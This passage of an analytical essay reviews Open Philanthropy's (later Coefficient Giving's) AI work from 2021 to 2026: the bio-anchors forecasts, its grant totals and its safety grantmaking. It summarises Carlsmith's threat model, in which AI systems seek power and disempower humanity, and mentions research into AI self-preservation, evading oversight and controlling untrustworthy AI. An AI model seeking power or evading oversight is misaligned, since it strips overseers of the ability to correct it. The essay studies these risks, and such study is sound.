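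Yudkowsky tried to show this by applying the model to the past. It seemed to imply that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that dominates modern AI. If so, the older techniques should have matched any deep learning result of 2021 when given 50 times the computing power, which Yudkowsky thought was plainly false. One could reply that a trend fitted to deep learning only has to hold within deep learning, but then the model leaves out the chance that someone finds the next paradigm.

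In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised, but valued the method for the limits it put on plausible dates. The evolution anchor is the clearest example. Cotra gave a 90% chance that, even with 2020 algorithms, transformative AI would need no more computation than evolution had used. Someone who expects that much computation to become affordable this century needs a good reason to think transformative AI will arrive later than that.

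This is a decent defence of a late limit. But Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, so the most disputed part of the forecast was the early years, where the model gave only an 8% chance of AI arriving by 2030.

### Revisions and the record to 2026

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had underestimated hardware. Her original estimate used an older Nvidia chip, the V100, although the A100 was two to three times as powerful. It also used rental prices, although big companies paid a third to half as much, and assumed that training runs used a third of a chip's capacity when about half had become realistic. Together these corrections mean that a dollar buys roughly 6 to 14 times as much computation. However, she became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

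More cautious inputs would have made the forecast worse. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) predicted several of the quantities in Cotra's model. Hadshar put their median answers into the model and got transformative AI around 2090. The superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, a figure already out of date in 2023. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the computation needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, although their question covered only image recognition.

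Cotra's forecast was furthest off on algorithms. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared the model with later data and found that she had been fairly close on spending and hardware prices. She had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about 3 times as efficient. Overall, she had forecast that the computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

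Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. Alexander cites later research suggesting that she should have assumed a faster rate instead, because easy tasks have less room left for improvement than frontier ones.

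The anchors mattered less than the argument over them suggested. Alexander found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's dates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. He also thought that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened by early 2026. Yudkowsky was right to expect shorter timelines, but most of the progress came from the existing paradigm.

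A more recent estimate widens the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. The comparison with Cotra's requirements also depends on the size of training runs. Epoch AI projected that the largest run of 2025 would use nearly 10²⁶ FLOP, while Cotra's assumptions had allowed for about 4 × 10²⁶.

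As a rough illustration, if a developer trained a model on 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and the sixfold annual rate had held since 2020, that compute would be worth about 47,000 times as much in 2020 terms, or 4.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra's own rates would have multiplied the 10²⁶ FLOP by between 3 and 8.

| Algorithmic progress | Gain over six years | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms | Compared with Cotra's medians |
|---|---|---|---|
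| Cotra: halving every 2 to 3.5 years | 3 to 8 times | 3–8 × 10²⁶ | Below all of them |
| Alexander's figure: threefold a year | 729 times | 7 × 10²⁸ | Above the lifetime anchor |
| Ho and colleagues: sixfold a year | 47,000 times | 4.7 × 10³⁰ | About half the short-horizon median |

On Cotra's original trends, the largest training runs would have reached 7 × 10²⁸ around 2029 or 2030, and 4.7 × 10³⁰ between about 2033 and 2035. On these assumptions, AI in 2026 is roughly three to nine years ahead of her schedule, depending on which rate is right. The uncertainty is large because a small error in a yearly rate compounds, and because an efficiency gain measured on today's models may not be equivalent to giving a 2020 algorithm that much more computing.

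Even the higher figure is thousands of times smaller than the medium-horizon median, the one Cotra thought most likely. She also set a very high bar, a single model that could raise economic growth about tenfold, from around 3% a year to 30%. The world economy is growing nowhere near that fast, so the requirements in her table could still turn out to be about right, but the dates she attached to them already look too late.

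## Spending and research after the review, 2021 to 2026

Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million in grants in 2021, well above its goal of over $200 million. Most of the extra money went to global health. Karnofsky and Berger announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations, up from $100 million in 2020, an increase about as large as the rise in the overall total. Both totals are minimums, but if the 2021 figure includes the full $300 million, giving to all other causes, including AI, may hardly have grown.

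The search for new causes also went roughly to plan. Open Philanthropy hired Santosh Harish to run grants on South Asian air quality and Norma Altshuler to run those on global aid policy. It was still looking for someone to run grants to effective altruism groups that focus on global health. It also left some older causes, giving its criminal justice programme $50 million to become an independent organisation, Just Impact. It made 27 full-time hires, up from nine the year before.

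The spending model is the only goal without a clear result. Favaloro and Gupta had built the model to decide how fast to spend, but the review of 2021 does not mention it. Berger and Favaloro did publish a new framework for comparing health and wellbeing grants.

### Two more reports on AI

Open Philanthropy had also planned at least two more reports on AI timelines and risks. It published two in 2021, one by Davidson and one by Carlsmith, though Davidson's is mainly about economic growth. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalled an early summary of the team's hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The earlier reports had mostly dealt with "soon", while Davidson's dealt with "big" and Carlsmith's with "bad".

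In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The argument depends on AI restoring the old feedback loop in which more output paid for more workers. A simple version of a standard growth model shows why that matters:

*Y* = *A* × *K*⁰·⁴ × *L*⁰·⁶

Here *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by about 32%. If AI can do all the work, machines take the place of labour and the equation becomes *Y* = *A* × *K*, so doubling the machines doubles output.

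If a fifth of output goes into new machines and nothing wears out, the economy grows at 0.2 × *A* a year, where *A* is the value of a year's output divided by the value of the machines that produce it. Growth is about 7% when *A* is one third and 30% when *A* is 1.5. Any research that raises *A* further also speeds up growth.

Davidson considered several objections, including that no leading economy has ever grown at anything like this rate and that new ideas seem to be getting harder to find. I think the most serious objection, for anyone who accepts the equation, is that a few essential tasks might still need people. Output would then depend on how fast people could do those tasks, however cheap everything else became. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible, with a chance of more than 10%, but far from certain.

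Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is about AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a system with slightly wrong goals may try to take power from the people who could correct it. Carlsmith broke the risk by 2070 down into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

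| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
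| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to over 10%. The estimate is a product of several probabilities, so it is very sensitive to small changes in them. If the first five were 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60%, the total would be about 20%. Outside reviewers' estimates ranged from far below 1% to over 75%.

One complaint about this method is that people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so a long chain of steps tends to produce a low estimate. Some routes to disaster may also skip a step. The chain still helps to show where two people disagree. For a longtermist grantmaker, even a 5% risk is enormous, so the exact figure probably mattered less than whether anyone could find grants that would reduce the risk.

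### Two portfolios and a growth target

In June 2021 Berger became co-chief executive and took charge of a new Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio, while Karnofsky ran the Longtermism portfolio. Berger's portfolio included farm animal welfare, so he oversaw both near-termist worldviews, the human-centric and the animal-inclusive. Berger and Karnofsky could each judge grants by their own portfolio's standards, much as in the 2018 plan for buckets. By the time Karnofsky left in April 2024, Berger was running the whole organisation.

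In the next annual review, published in 2022, Karnofsky and Berger set an explicit growth target. They aimed to roughly double the 2021 spending total in 2022 and triple it by 2025, and planned to hire more than 100 people over four years. The spending targets covered all causes together, with no separate figure for AI or longtermist grants.

Open Philanthropy seems to have missed both spending targets, though the published totals are too rounded to be certain. It recommended over $650 million in 2022, about 1.6 times the 2021 figure of $400 million. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported over $1 billion for 2025, about 2.5 times the 2021 figure. Tripling it would have required $1.2 billion.

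Berger's remarks in a 2026 interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), suggest that the 2025 total was close to $1 billion. He said the organisation was about 10% of the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025, and he described $40 billion a year as four or five Gates Foundations, which puts the Gates Foundation at $8–10 billion a year. Over $200 million of the 2025 total came from donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures' own giving had probably only about doubled since 2021.

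The shortfall in 2022 had two causes. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company and the main source of Moskovitz's fortune, lost nearly two thirds of their value that year. After FTX collapsed in November, Open Philanthropy also paused most new longtermist commitments while it reconsidered its standards.

### The slow start on technical safety

Technical AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, was slow to receive funding even when money was available. In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted only $28 million for this research in Open Philanthropy's public grants database that year. About two thirds of that was for testing AI systems, and the post objected that very little was going directly into making them safe.

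Berger largely agreed about the amount. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, he put the full year's technical safety commitments at roughly $50 million and called the pace too slow. The later letter gives $46 million. The LessWrong count is lower partly because it stopped before the end of the year, and public grant listings can lag behind decisions. About $25 million of the full-year figure was for better tests of what AI agents can do, so the complaint about the balance of grants is also fairly well supported. But OpenAI, Anthropic and the American and British governments were already using some of these tests to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

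Berger attributed the slow start mainly to Open Philanthropy's trouble hiring qualified senior people and to its disappointing earlier technical grants. Cotra, who had managed the programme, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possible arrival of transformative AI within a few years. Favaloro took over after a search for an experienced outside replacement failed.

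The disappointment is understandable, because many of the risks that worried researchers in 2020 could only be studied in theory. No existing system was capable enough to show them. By 2024 researchers could look for signs of self-preservation or attempts to evade oversight in real models, and Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had been slow to see how much this raised the value of technical work. The hiring problem looks more like a result of Open Philanthropy's decision to make hiring a low priority in 2020.

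### From $46 million to over $1 billion

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for at least $40 million in technical safety grants and simplified its approval process. It made over 200 technical safety grants that year, worth $157 million in total, more than three times the $46 million it had given in 2024. In the March 2026 letter, Berger still warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use more money later.

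Spending rose sharply anyway. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, the organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new groups). It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

This wider category explains why published figures for the same year can differ so much.

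| Year | All causes | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Technical safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over $400 million | Not given | Not given |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | Roughly $650 million, inferred from growth of over 50% in 2025 | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | On track for $2 billion or more | On track for over $1 billion | Not given |

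On these figures, technical research made up about 27% of the wider category in 2024 and 45% in 2025. The category's description does not include AI policy, so total AI giving may have been higher.

The 2026 total is less certain. Smith reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion. In the same interview, Berger said it had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025, which would put it past $2 billion by late August. The announced amounts also suggest a total above $2 billion. GiveWell's allocation was $1 billion, AI was on track for over $1 billion, and biosecurity had already received over $150 million, before counting farm animal welfare or scientific research. The $2 billion may be a cautious estimate, or GiveWell may distribute some of its allocation after the year ends.

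The GiveWell money was an increase from $175 million that July. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) described this as a one-off surge. The reasoning was much the same as in the 2020 spending model, because the organisation now expected far more money from Good Ventures and other donors in the coming years. To spend this much, it halved its standard for health and wellbeing grants. It would now pay up to about $100 to save a year of healthy life, up from the roughly $50 implied by the old standard.

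The possibility of transformative AI was also a secondary reason to spend the health money faster. If people handle the technology safely, it could make the world so much richer that later health donations would be less necessary. In 2020, however, Karnofsky had expected the AI research to matter much less for near-termist giving.

### Larger grants and too few grantmakers

The largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026 and the grant's announcement to July. The $160 million total is a little more than Open Philanthropy gave to all technical safety work in 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, however, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing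 the work needs.

Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. It hopes to find either stronger grounds for confidence that a system is safe or evidence of why such confidence is hard to get. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after first speaking with Resolution, which is quick for a grant of that size, especially to a new organisation with no other initial funders to share the decision.

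Other large commitments included more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. As in 2020, multi-year grants inflate the year's total.

Staff remained scarcer than money. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, granting $1 billion a year would take between 10 and 33 such people. With one fewer hire, the money that person would have granted usually went unspent for another year.

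A commenter who had made grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. The commenter could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, and the fund had chosen such groups in a month or two with temporary staff. The grantmaker replied that some groups were trying to rely less on Coefficient Giving, some could only use more money in ways that fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, and others were waiting for staff to review them. New recruits would also spend much of their time finding founders for projects that didn't exist yet, which takes far longer than assessing applications.

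I think the commenter has the stronger argument about groups in that last queue, where a quick decision would do little harm. The argument is weaker for new organisations, because money alone can't produce a founder. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. It particularly hoped to attract staff from the leading AI companies. It had also simplified its approval rules so that a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator.

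### The researchers leave

Berger wrote in the March 2026 letter that people who expected artificial general intelligence soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. He had spent most of his career on global health and had at first doubted that AI risk was as important, or as easy to address, as his colleagues thought. For several years he had half expected progress to slow, but it hadn't. Claire Zabel was by then leading a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the other AI teams kept funding work that would be useful if it arrived later.

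Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith, who had done the most to investigate these questions, all left in 2025, Carlsmith to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Berger was sorry to lose them but took it as a good sign that outside organisations such as Forethought and METR could now support this kind of research. He also thought that a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety research was still far from a funding plan, and that Coefficient Giving needed people who could turn one into the other. Rebuilding an AI research team was only a "potential priority" for 2026, although the grants it would guide were about to triple.

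### Money from AI companies

Much of the expected growth depends on the companies whose products worry the grantmakers. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

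Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable, and Canelakes (2026) pointed out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that its value rises and falls with the share price. Berger told Smith he had basically no idea how much of the new money would come through Coefficient Giving.

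A fall in AI shares could therefore hit several safety funders at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz and other funders were heavily exposed to AI and asked how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person who replied thought the chance was "not that low". Another suggested that a crash might be tolerable, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That argument would not apply to GiveWell's charities. Coefficient Giving had warned that the future money behind their $1 billion depended on "some extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive.
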